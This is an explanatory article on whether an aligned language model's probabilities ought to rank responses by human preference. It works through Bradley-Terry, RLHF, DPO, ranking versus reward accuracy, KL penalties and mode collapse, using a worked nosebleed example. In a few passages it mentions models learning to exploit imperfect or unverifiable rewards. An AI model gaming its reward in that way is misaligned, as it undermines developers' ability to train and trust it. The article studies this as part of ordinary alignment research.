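# Should an Aligned Language Model's Probabilities Rank Responses by Human Preference?

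## What it would mean for probabilities to rank responses

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its vocabulary consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point in a text it gives every token a probability of coming next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Developers first train a *base model* to predict text, then train it further on human judgements about which answers are better. The result is a *tuned model*, which is roughly what people mean by an "aligned" one.

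Both stages of training work by changing the same probabilities. This has suggested to many researchers that a tuned model should ideally give the higher probability to whichever of two responses people prefer. Whether this is a sensible goal depends on what a response's probability is supposed to express, and there is more than one possible answer.

### How a response gets a probability

The probability of a whole response is a product. The model gives the first token a probability, then the second token a probability in light of the first, and so on:

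$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $\pi$ is the model. The last token is a special end-of-text token. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) points out that this token lets the model spread its probability over responses of every length.

Given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", a model might assign probability 0.6 to "Paris" as the first token, then 0.5 to a full stop and 0.9 to the end marker. The reply "Paris." then has probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27. The reply "The capital of France is Paris." might start with a token of probability 0.3, followed by tokens of probability 0.9, 0.95, 0.95, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, and 0.9 for the end marker, which gives a total of about 0.20. The short reply is more probable, but these probabilities don't reflect a judgement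 that it is better. Each extra token multiplies the total by a number below one. A 200-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.8 has a total probability of about 4 in 10²⁰, so researchers nearly always work with logarithms.

Some of them also divide the logarithm by the number of tokens, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. This reverses the order in the example, where the short reply scores −0.44 per token and the long one −0.20. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) report results both ways in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, but note that nobody has a clear method for generating text from length-normalized probabilities.

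To write a response, the program usually *samples*: it draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Without further adjustment, this produces "Paris." about 27 times in 100. A setting called *temperature*, T, changes the odds by raising each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. At T = 0.5, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into what the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls *greedy search*, which takes the most probable token at each step. Greedy search can miss the *mode*, the single most probable response, because a probable first token may lead only to improbable continuations. *Beam search* reduces that risk by extending several partial responses at once.

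### How preferences enter the training

The raw material is the *preference pair*: two responses to one prompt, with a label saying which one people preferred. To get from labels to numbers, researchers usually assume the *Bradley-Terry model*. Each response has a *reward* $r$, a number for how good it is, and the chance that a person prefers A to B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

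Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 1.1 gives the higher-reward response about a 75% chance. Adding ten to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves these chances the same, so only the differences between those rewards matter. The assumption also more or less rules out circles, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Real preferences contain such circles, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*.

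Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses the pairs in two steps. Developers train a separate reward model to predict the labels. Then they train the language model to produce responses that earn a high reward, while a penalty holds it close to the *reference model*, the model it started from. The quantity to maximize is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

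The second term, the KL divergence, averages the logarithm of $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the tuned model's own responses, and a larger beta ($\beta$) keeps the tuned model closer to the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text like its training text, and without the penalty the language model may collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

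Their own method, known as DPO, drops the separate reward model. It defines an *implicit reward* from the language model itself,

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

and puts that into the Bradley-Terry formula. Training then adjusts $\pi$ so that the formula predicts the human labels as well as possible. A response earns a high implicit reward by having become much more probable than it was in the reference model. It may still be improbable.

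### Frequency, popularity and quality

Suppose someone asks a chatbot "How do I stop a nosebleed?" and there are only four candidate responses. The figures below are invented.

| Response | How often people write it | Choice share | Quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Tilt your head back." | 50% | 25% | 1 |
| B. "Lean forward and pinch the soft part of your nose for ten minutes." | 30% | 30% | 9 |
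| C. The advice in B, inside three friendly paragraphs about what causes nosebleeds | 5% | 40% | 7 |
| D. "It will stop by itself." | 15% | 5% | 4 |

Training on text aims for the first column. *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, 2022) describes the ideal case, in which the training data hold many different responses to each prompt and the model's probabilities come to match how often each occurs. (Most real datasets hold one response per prompt, so the model has to generalize.) A perfect predictor would therefore give the highest probability to A, a popular mistake that sends blood down the throat. Rafailov and colleagues use a similar case to explain why prediction is not enough. Developers may want a model to recognize a misconception that half of people hold, but not to assert it in half of its answers.

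*Choice share* is the proportion of people who would pick a response if they saw all four. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) takes the standard formula for it from economics, the multinomial logit, in which a response's share is $e^{r}$ divided by the sum of $e^{r}$ over all the responses on offer. With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry model again. Using the table's figures, C would beat B in 40/(40+30), or 57%, of head-to-head comparisons.

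However, a response's share of the votes depends on which other responses are offered. If a lightly reworded copy of C were added, C's supporters would probably split between the two versions, giving each 20%. B would then come first with 30%, even though nobody's preferences about the advice had changed. (The logit formula doesn't capture this, because it assumes the copy takes votes from every response in proportion to its share.) The probability of an exact string has the same weakness, because a model that favours some piece of advice must divide its probability among all the ways of wording it.

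Quality differs from both. B does not get worse when someone rewords it, two responses can both deserve a 9, and the scores need not sum to a fixed total. A score of 9 out of 10 therefore doesn't determine how often a model should give that answer, and somebody has to choose a rule for converting scores into probabilities. In the table, a nurse scored the responses and put B above C, reasoning that a person who is bleeding wants one sentence, while the public liked the friendly paragraphs.

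From most to least, the responses rank A, B, D, C by frequency; C, B, A, D by popularity; and B, C, D, A by quality. The probabilities a model assigns to these responses can follow at most one of these orders.

### How strong is the ideal?

Even after settling on human preference as the thing to match, people can ask for more or less of a match.

The weakest requirement is that whenever more people prefer one response to another, the model gives it a higher probability, by any margin. Probabilities of 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22 for C, B, A and D would satisfy it. This is enough for a developer who always shows users the most probable response, since only the top place matters. But a developer who samples at temperature 1 would show D 22% of the time, though only 5% of people want it.

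A stronger requirement is that each response's probability equal its choice share. The probabilities then still rank the responses correctly, and sampling reproduces the spread of people's tastes. But the model would also tell about a quarter of users to tilt their heads back, because that is the choice share of the response giving that advice.

The most extreme version puts nearly all the probability on the best response, say 0.97 on C, and leaves the order of the rest open. Raheja and Pochhi state the underlying theorem that a model maximizing expected reward with no penalty gives probability 1 to the response with the highest reward. The 30% of people who would have chosen B hardly ever see it. Unless people are close to unanimous, a model can't both concentrate probability on the best response and match the proportion of people who prefer each one, so "the probabilities should reflect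 human preference" doesn't specify which it should do.

### Three scores that can disagree

Researchers check tuned models against preferences using several measures with easily confused names. *Ranking accuracy*, as Chen and colleagues define it, is the share of preference pairs in which the model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the other. *Reward accuracy* compares the implicit rewards of the two responses, which depend on how much the probability of each has changed relative to the reference model. For *win rate*, the model writes new responses instead of scoring existing pairs, and the measure is how often judges prefer them to another model's.

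The nosebleed prompt alone shows that they can differ. In this example, the reference model's probabilities equal the table's first column, and tuning moves them to 0.30 for A, 0.45 for B, 0.20 for C and 0.05 for D. The pair to test is the one in which people preferred C to A.

- Ranking accuracy counts a failure, because 0.20 is less than 0.30.
- Reward accuracy counts a success. C became four times as probable and A fell to six tenths of its old value, so with a beta of 0.1 the implicit rewards are 0.14 and −0.05.
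- The win rate against the reference model is about 55%, if judges choose between responses in line with the choice shares and identical responses count as half a win. About half of the gain over 50% comes from the drop in D, an unpopular response that was not in the pair.

A model can also have high ranking accuracy and a low win rate. Suppose it gives C a probability of one in a million, A one in ten million, and everything else to gibberish. It ranks the pair correctly, but its win rate would be very low because almost all its samples would be gibberish. Chen and colleagues note that training a model to be a strong classifier of preference pairs could maximize ranking accuracy without producing good text. They still think ranking accuracy matters more in practice than reward accuracy, since users get samples from the model and never from its ratio to a reference model, but they do not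 recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

Information is also lost before any of these scores is calculated. Chen and colleagues report that most preference datasets either use a single rater or publish only the majority label. A 57% preference then looks the same as a 99% preference, so such data can test the order version of the ideal but can hardly test the proportions version.

### Where the ideal came from

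Researchers treated the most probable output as the best one before neural language models existed. In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990) at IBM gave every pair of sentences a number and used the frequency reading, interpreting it as "the probability that a translator will produce" one sentence when presented with the other. Their system then searched for the most probable sentence because choosing it minimizes the chance of error.

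That argument assumes there is a right answer. In IBM's 1993 follow-up, *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation*, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues supplied one by imagining that a French speaker has an English sentence in mind, which the system must recover. Yet both papers say that a sentence usually has many acceptable translations and that choosing among them is largely a matter of taste. Minimizing the chance of error gives little guidance for such choices.

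The 1990 paper also contains what may be one of the earliest tests of probability as a ranking of quality. The IBM group shuffled the words of each sentence and ranked the possible arrangements from best to worst by the probability their language model assigned them. The most probable arrangement matched the original for 24 of 38 short sentences, kept the meaning for another 8, and was garbage for the other 6.

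Neural translation systems used the same rule. Sutskever and colleagues defined their system's output as the most likely translation and searched for it with beam search. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019) used an exact search instead and found that the most probable translation was often the empty string.

One response was to change the probabilities. In *BRIO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) aimed to make a news summarization model give higher scores to better summaries. They argued that ordinary training doesn't do this because it raises the probability of one reference summary without regard to the order of the others. When they compared the best and worst of a standard model's candidate summaries, judged by word overlap with the reference, the model gave the better one a higher probability only 54.8% of the time. Training with an added ranking loss raised this to 79.6%. A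 model trained on the ranking loss alone could still score summaries but could no longer write them, an early sign that ranking texts and producing them are separate skills, even when both use the same probabilities.

Zhao, Khalman and colleagues did something similar later in 2022 and named it sequence likelihood calibration. The name invites confusion. A forecaster is calibrated when events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. In their method, a model is calibrated when its more probable outputs are the ones that more closely resemble a reference text. For a better candidate $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$, training minimizes

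$$\max(0,\; m - \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) + \log \pi(y^- \mid x))$$

which reaches zero once the better candidate leads by a margin $m$.

Researchers began using human preference in this line of work in the spring of 2023. In *RRHF*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected several responses to each prompt from models and people, scored them with a reward model trained on human preferences, and trained a language model to give higher-scoring responses larger length-normalized probabilities. They proposed that the result could serve as both a language model and a reward model, and on held-out pairs it put the preferred response first 62% of the time, up from 45%. A month later, in *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) kept the margin loss above but used human preferences to determine which summary counted as better. Raters who saw four summaries side by side chose the new model's as best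 73% of the time. Its summaries had also grown from about 24 words to 38, though it stayed ahead when the researchers compared summaries of similar length. The 73% figure is a kind of win rate, and it doesn't measure how well the model's probabilities rank a given pair.

DPO appeared the same month, with the subtitle *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. Rafailov and colleagues wrote that its update "increases the relative log probability of preferred to dispreferred responses". RRHF and SLiC-HF put the model's own probabilities into the ranking loss, whereas the DPO loss contains only the ratios of those probabilities to the reference model's. DPO therefore directly trains the comparison that reward accuracy measures, though a reader who knew the other two methods could easily think it promised the same ranking as they did. In 2024, Chen and colleagues described it as conventional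 wisdom that preference training makes preferred outputs more likely than dispreferred ones. When they tested this, most of the tuned models ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly.

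## Theory: what the training objectives ask of the probabilities

When a tuned model ranks fewer than 60% of preference pairs correctly, training may have fallen short of its objective, or the objective itself may allow wrong rankings. For RLHF and DPO, researchers can tell these explanations apart, because a short calculation gives the exact probabilities that a perfectly trained model would have.

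### The best possible model under RLHF

Written as a sum over the responses to a single prompt, the quantity that RLHF maximizes is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

To find the maximum, start by building a new set of probabilities. Multiply each response's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then divide by the total, $Z(x)$, so that the results sum to one:

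$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. If this expression replaces $r$ in the first formula, the reference probabilities cancel and leave

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $J$ is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) contains a compact version of this proof, and Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on the same result.

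In the nosebleed example, the choice shares were 25% for response A ("Tilt your head back"), 30% for B (the short correct advice), 40% for C (the correct advice inside friendly paragraphs), and 5% for D ("It will stop by itself"). In the logit formula, the logarithms of these shares can be used as the rewards. A perfectly trained model would then have the following probabilities.

| | A | B | C | D | Order |
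|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 30% | 5% | 15% | A, B, D, C |
| Beta = 1 | 52% | 37% | 8% | 3% | A, B, C, D |
| Beta = 0.25 | 34% | 43% | 23% | under 0.1% | B, A, C, D |
| Beta = 0.1 | 6% | 24% | 70% | under 0.1% | C, B, A, D |
| Beta = 0.05 | 0.1% | 2% | 98% | under 0.1% | C, B, A, D |

With a beta of 1, the harmful answer A remains the most probable, and its probability rises slightly. With a beta of 0.25, ranking the answers by probability doesn't match their order by frequency, popularity or quality. The probabilities follow the popularity order once beta falls below about 0.16, and by 0.05 the model almost always answers C.

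The popularity order is present in every tuned row, but it is in the *change* from the reference model. At a beta of 1, C has become 1.65 times as probable as it was, B 1.24 times and A 1.03 times, while D has dropped to about a fifth. This holds in general, because rearranging the formula for $\pi^*$ gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x)$$

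The left side is DPO's implicit reward, and the last term is the same for every response to the prompt. A perfectly trained model therefore has perfect reward accuracy. Its ranking accuracy can still be poor, because its probabilities depend on the reference model's probabilities as well as on the reward.

### How much of the reference model's order survives

Comparing two responses to the same prompt makes $Z$ cancel as well. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between their rewards equals $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$, where $a$ is the share of raters who prefer the first response. Chen and colleagues combine these facts into a formula for the tuned model's odds:

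$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

It describes the result of perfect training with either RLHF or DPO, given the true share of people who prefer each response.

Suppose 80% of raters prefer $y_1$, but the reference model's log-probability for $y_2$ is 20 nats (units of natural logarithm) higher, which makes $y_2$ about 485 million ($e^{20}$) times as probable. The preference odds are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. With a beta of 0.1, training adds 1.39 / 0.1 = 13.9 nats in favour of $y_1$. $y_1$ is still about 6 nats behind, so $y_2$ remains more than 400 times as probable even in a perfectly trained model. With a beta of 0.05, training adds 27.7 nats and $y_1$ ends up about 8 nats ahead. The order flips at a beta of about 0.07.

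Length alone can produce a deficit of 20 nats, for example when a response is 90 tokens longer than the other one in its pair and each extra token has probability 0.8. Chen and colleagues note that the preferred response is usually the longer one.

Developers could choose a very small beta, but beta applies to the whole training run, and each pair has its own flipping point. A beta of 0.07 is just small enough to correct the pair above. At that beta, an 80% preference between two responses that were equally likely under the reference model becomes odds of 485 million to 1. A beta small enough to overturn a large error therefore also pushes the less popular response's probability close to zero in pairs where there was no error to correct.

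How often this matters depends on how many real pairs have large deficits and weak preferences. Chen and colleagues estimated this on the AlpacaFarm validation set by putting the reference models' probabilities and the recorded shares of raters who preferred each response into the formula. For four public models, they calculated the ranking accuracy that perfect training would give across a range of betas. With ordinary, unnormalized probabilities, the lowest accuracy for any model was 67%, the medians ranged from 93% to 99%, and the highest was 100% for all four. These estimates may be too high, because a small panel of raters who happen to agree gives $a = 1$ and infinite odds. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing one rater's verdict with unanimity. Even so, the formula seems to explain only part of the errors in real models, whose accuracies on the same data were far lower.

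The DPO objective guarantees a correct ranking in one case. If the reference model already orders a pair correctly, and training brings the DPO loss on that pair down to 0.6 or less, the tuned model must order it correctly too, because a loss below about 0.69 means that training has raised the preferred response's probability relative to the other's. Chen and colleagues call this result a sanity check and "somewhat moot", because reference models order so many pairs incorrectly to begin with.

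### The reference model as a prior

The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same form as Bayes' theorem, which revises a belief by multiplying the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescaling. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the formula as an actual Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence, and the tuned model as the posterior, or revised belief.

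In the nosebleed example, the evidence is that ten people, choosing independently, all picked the response. With a beta of 0.1, $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the choice share to the tenth power, which is the chance of that happening. If somebody wrote a response in the usual way, and ten people then all chose it from the four on offer, the tuned model's probability for each response is the probability that it was the one written. For C, this is 70%. A beta of 0.05 corresponds to twenty people.

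Nobody would use that question to forecast what people write, because it includes the strangers. It also doesn't rank responses by value, because a common response needs fewer votes than a rare one to reach the same probability. The probability combines both kinds of information, and someone who sees only the probability can't separate them.

Korbak prefers this view because it explains why the penalty should be there. Without it, the best model puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, or on several responses if they tie. *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, a blog post based on the paper, gives the example of a model that earned a reward of 1 for any text containing "Paris" and 0 otherwise. Infinitely many sentences contain the word, and a second mention earned nothing extra, yet the model settled into a narrow set of texts that mentioned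 Paris as often as possible. The post treats such collapse as a flaw in the training objective, separate from errors in the reward. It argues that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and one response was the best, people wouldn't want a language model to produce only that response.

Several readers disputed this in the comments. One wrote that developers should often aim for a model with no randomness at all, since "the optimal action is not random", and that anyone who wants ten different answers should reward variety. On this view, staying close to the original text distribution is a stopgap. Another commenter replied that people may never give reliable feedback on hard questions, such as whether a statement is true. In that case, staying near existing data protects against learning to exploit bad feedback, and it is also the principled choice for a model whose purpose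 is to predict the world.

Korbak answered that this is mostly a philosophical difference over whether a language model should be a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts. Neither view gives a reason to rank all responses by preference. A decision-maker needs only the top response, so the order of the rest is unimportant. If the model instead represents a distribution over texts, its probabilities should be sensible throughout, but there is no reason for them to follow preference.

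The Bayesian view also shows that $\pi^*$ is one target among many. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, separate the choice of a target from the method of approximating it, and describe two other targets. If the only rule is "no curse words", the target can be the original model with every response that contains a curse word removed and the rest scaled up, so that the permitted responses keep their relative probabilities. People may also want half of the characters in a model's stories to be women. That preference is about the whole collection of outputs, so neither a score for a single story nor a ranking of responses can express it. A model could therefore satisfy the ranking ideal on every prompt and still fail at something people care about.

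### A theory built on the ideal

The strongest formal case for making probabilities follow preference is *Beyond RLHF* (2025). It starts from a complaint about earlier theory. Researchers had proved that various algorithms converge on the best model under the RLHF objective, but this doesn't show why anyone should want that model. *Beyond RLHF* instead supposes that there is an ideal language model, here called $\pi^\dagger$, and that people's choices reveal its probabilities:

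$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{\pi^\dagger(y_1 \mid x)^{\gamma}}{\pi^\dagger(y_1 \mid x)^{\gamma} + \pi^\dagger(y_2 \mid x)^{\gamma}}$$

The parameter gamma ($\gamma$) sets how strongly preferences depend on probabilities, and in practice it usually lies between 0 and 1. If gamma is 1 and 80% of people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, the ideal model assigns $y_1$ four times the probability of $y_2$. If gamma is 0.1, the factor is about a million. For any positive gamma, the ideal model assigns a higher probability to the response that more people prefer. The formula behind these results is in effect Chen and colleagues' pairwise formula without the reference model and with gamma in place of beta.

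The paper derives three ways of training a model towards this target:

- *Preference maximum likelihood* adjusts the model until the formula above predicts the human labels as well as possible. The loss for each pair is $-\log \sigma\big(\gamma \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi(y^- \mid x)}\big)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $y^+$ is the preferred response. DPO's loss looks much the same, but it subtracts the reference model's log odds inside the bracket.
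- *Preference distillation* first trains a reward model, which might estimate that 80% of people would prefer one response in a pair. The language model then learns to reproduce that 80%, where a bare label would have told it only which response won.
- *Reverse KL minimization* is RLHF with an added bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability. Gamma sets the size of the bonus.

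For each method, *Beyond RLHF* proves that the trained model approaches the ideal one as the number of preference pairs, $n$, grows. The bound for preference maximum likelihood has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\dagger \,\|\, \hat\pi)\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{C}{\gamma^2} \cdot \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the trained model, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate models and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. Doubling the data halves the bound. $C$ measures how well the responses in the dataset cover those the ideal model would write, and it is large when they cover them badly. The proof also requires that the ideal model be one of the candidates and that log probabilities stay within a fixed range. The constants hidden by the $\lesssim$ sign grow exponentially with that range, which is a serious weakness for language models, where two reasonable responses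 can differ by tens of nats. The bound for reverse KL minimization is better, because the coverage problem affects only the reward model, which is easier to learn. The paper presents this as the first theoretical explanation for why RLHF tends to outperform DPO in practice.

*Beyond RLHF* also argues that ordinary RLHF faces a dilemma over beta. A learning method would normally rely less on its starting point as data accumulate. If developers shrink beta to achieve this, the best model becomes deterministic and gives one answer to each prompt. If they keep beta fixed, the model remains tied to the reference model however much data they collect. In a toy experiment with ten prompts and ten possible responses, RLHF's distance from the ideal model levelled off above zero, even with the best beta for each amount of data, while the distance for reverse KL minimization kept shrinking.

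The mathematics is right, but whether a fixed beta counts as a failure depends on the target. On Korbak's reading, extra preference pairs improve the developer's estimate of how the strangers would vote but don't change how many of them vote, so the prior is supposed to keep its influence. In the toy experiment, the researchers used their own formula to generate the preferences from the ideal model, so they measured RLHF against a target other than its own.

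The general difficulty with using *Beyond RLHF* to support the ranking ideal is that the paper openly assumes what is in dispute, that the ideal model must give the preferred response a higher probability. Its theorems show that these methods will find such a model if that is what people want, but they can't show that people want it. With a gamma of 1, the ideal model for the nosebleed question would reproduce the choice shares, including the share for the harmful advice.

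The paper defends the assumption partly on the grounds that the Bradley-Terry model is conventional and that the approach could be extended to other models of preference. Its more interesting argument is that every theory of alignment has to connect preferences to a desired model somehow. Earlier work did so by assuming that a particular reward should be maximized, an assumption no better justified than this one. The paper argues that, because the new methods closely resemble DPO and RLHF, it is making "the hidden assumptions of existing methods explicit".

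That is a fair reply to other theorists, but it is less convincing as a description of RLHF and DPO, because their optimal models don't satisfy the new formula unless the reference model assigns the responses equal probability. *Beyond RLHF* recovers RLHF only in the limit where gamma goes to zero, where the ideal model becomes deterministic.

In practice the proposed methods also keep a penalty for leaving the reference model, although the convergence proofs leave it out. An appendix works out the consequence for reverse KL minimization. The best model is then proportional to

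$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\frac{\beta}{\beta+\gamma}} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta+\gamma}\right)$$

The reference model's probabilities still count, but they are raised to a power below one, which shrinks the differences between their logs. With beta and gamma both at 0.05, the 20-nat deficit from the earlier example counts as only 10. The 80% preference adds 13.9 nats, as it did with a beta of 0.1, so the better response is now about 4 nats ahead. The entropy bonus therefore makes correct rankings more likely, though a large enough deficit would still leave the better response ranked lower.

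The experiments are encouraging about text quality. When a 6.9-billion-parameter model summarized online posts and GPT-4 judged the summaries, preference maximum likelihood beat human-written summaries 59.0% of the time, compared with 55.6% for DPO. Reverse KL minimization beat them 84.0% of the time, compared with 82.0% for RLHF. In general chat, preference maximum likelihood scored 53.2% to DPO's 44.7% on one benchmark and was level with DPO on another. These win rates and judges' scores don't measure ranking accuracy.

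### Near-ties and exact ties

Even without the reference model, the formula would still contain the exponential. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) examines how the exponential affects responses of similar quality. Suppose two responses are equally probable under the reference model, and one has a reward 0.1 higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gap means that 52.5% of people prefer the higher-reward response, which is close to indifference. With a beta of 0.1, the optimal model makes that response 2.7 times as probable as the other. With a beta of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the factor is $e^{100}$, or more than $10^{43}$.

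Both models rank the responses correctly, so both satisfy the weakest form of the ranking ideal. But the second model would in practice never produce the response that 47.5% of people prefer. Some papers describe the KL penalty as a safeguard against this. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that with any beta above zero, the best model gives every response some probability, provided the reference model does, and concludes that collapse cannot happen. But a probability of one in $10^{43}$ satisfies the theorem, so the theorem does not rule out collapse in practice.

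Exact ties in reward cause a different problem. When a program can check answers, as in much of mathematics, developers often give every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong one a reward of 0. The exponential terms for two correct answers then cancel, so their odds stay the same as in the reference model. If one correct proof began 100 times as probable as another, it remains so at every beta above zero. A reader who took the tuned model's probabilities as a measure of quality would conclude that the first proof was far better. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) derive the same property for standard reinforcement learning in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*. They also show that a newer method can widen the gap even at its optimum. In that method, a copy of the model is given one correct answer and acts as teacher. It gives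 higher probability to answers that resemble the one it was given, and that answer is more often a common one.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the tie prediction by asking a 3-billion-parameter language model to pick 1 or 2 at random, with an equal reward for either. Across many values of beta and several repetitions, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the base model had favoured. Under the formula, training should leave the base model's leaning unchanged, but here the leaning grew until the other answer disappeared. Unless the base model almost never chose 2, something about the training process must have added to the effect. Nicolicioiu and colleagues likewise attribute some narrowing to the optimization process and some, in self-distillation, to the target itself.

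A cleaner test used an artificial problem with 100 possible outputs. One good output had a reward of 0.75 and a log probability of −4.05 under the reference model, and a better one had a reward of 1 and a log probability of −5.95. Their order by probability should flip when beta equals the reward gap divided by the gap in log probabilities, or 0.25 / 1.90 = 0.132. In the simulations, the lower-reward output was still more probable at a beta of 0.15, and the higher-reward one was more probable at 0.10.

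Some current training omits the penalty by setting beta to zero. According to *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026), this is common for tasks with checkable answers, while the penalty has been of most interest where the reward is harder to verify and a model could learn to exploit it. With beta at zero, the objective does not determine how probability is divided among equally correct answers, so the division depends on the starting model and the course of training.

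### Choosing a different target

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that developers should decide what distribution they want and then design rewards that produce it. Their own proposal, mode anchored reward augmentation or MARA, aims for equal probability on all good responses. The developer chooses a threshold for "good". Among the good responses in a batch, the program picks the one that the reference model finds most probable and calls it the anchor, $z$. Every good response $y$ then receives a new reward:

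$$\bar r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + r(z)$$

Responses below the threshold keep their old rewards. The adjustment is a bonus for improbable responses, sized so that the reference probability of $y$ cancels out of the best model. Suppose two correct answers have reference probabilities of 10% and 0.1%, each has a reward of 1, and beta is 0.1. The target of ordinary training is about 99% on the first and 1% on the second. MARA raises the second answer's reward to 1.46, which makes the target an even split.

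When choosing between 1 and 2, the model learned to give the two numbers almost equally often in many of the MARA runs. The results in ordinary chat were more modest. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model on real user conversations and scored its answers to new prompts with a second reward model that wasn't used in training. Answers from the two standard methods averaged 1.28 and 1.32, while those from the two versions of MARA averaged 1.45 and 1.60. The estimated number of distinct ideas in ten answers rose from about 3.9 to 4.1 and 4.6, with margins of error around 0.25. But on a measure of how far apart the answers were in meaning, MARA did no better than the standard methods, and all the tuned models scored below the untuned one.

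The same pattern appeared in drug design, where a language model writes molecules as strings of characters. On one task, MARA found 6,834 different high-scoring molecules within a fixed budget, compared with 6,569 for a leading method, but a measure of how widely the molecules spread across chemical types fell from 67 to 59. Giving every good string equal probability apparently doesn't give every good type of molecule equal probability, which would make sense if some types can be written as many more strings than others.

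MARA also gives up part of the preference ranking by design. It gives all responses above the threshold the same probability, whether they are superb or merely good, so the probabilities can separate good responses from bad ones but can't rank the good ones by preference. That may be all a developer needs when answers are simply right or wrong.

Training can also make probabilities rank responses by quality without giving all the probability to one response. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which leads to a model whose probabilities are proportional to the rewards. With the nurse's scores for the nosebleed answers (1, 9, 7 and 4), A would get 5%, B 43%, C 33% and D 19%. However, the rule requires scores with a meaningful zero, and rewards learned from preference pairs don't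 have one. Adding ten to all four scores leaves every Bradley-Terry preference unchanged, but under this rule it would raise the share of users told "Tilt your head back" from 5% to 18%.

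## Theory: why the most probable text need not be the best

Even a good training objective leaves some obstacles, which come from the nature of probability and text. The most probable response can be unlike anything the model usually writes. A good answer's probability is split among its possible wordings, and the probability of each wording shrinks with every extra token. Worthless strings also vastly outnumber good ones. Better training helps with some of these problems more than others.

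### Typical text and the most probable text

Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times, and it has a 60% chance of landing heads on each toss. The most probable sequence is all heads, because heads is the likelier result on every toss. It is 1.5⁴⁰, or about 11 million, times as probable as any given sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails, because changing each of the 40 tails to heads multiplies the probability by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Yet almost certainly nobody will ever see it, because its probability is only about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. There are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ sequences with exactly 60 heads, and together they come up about 8% of the time.

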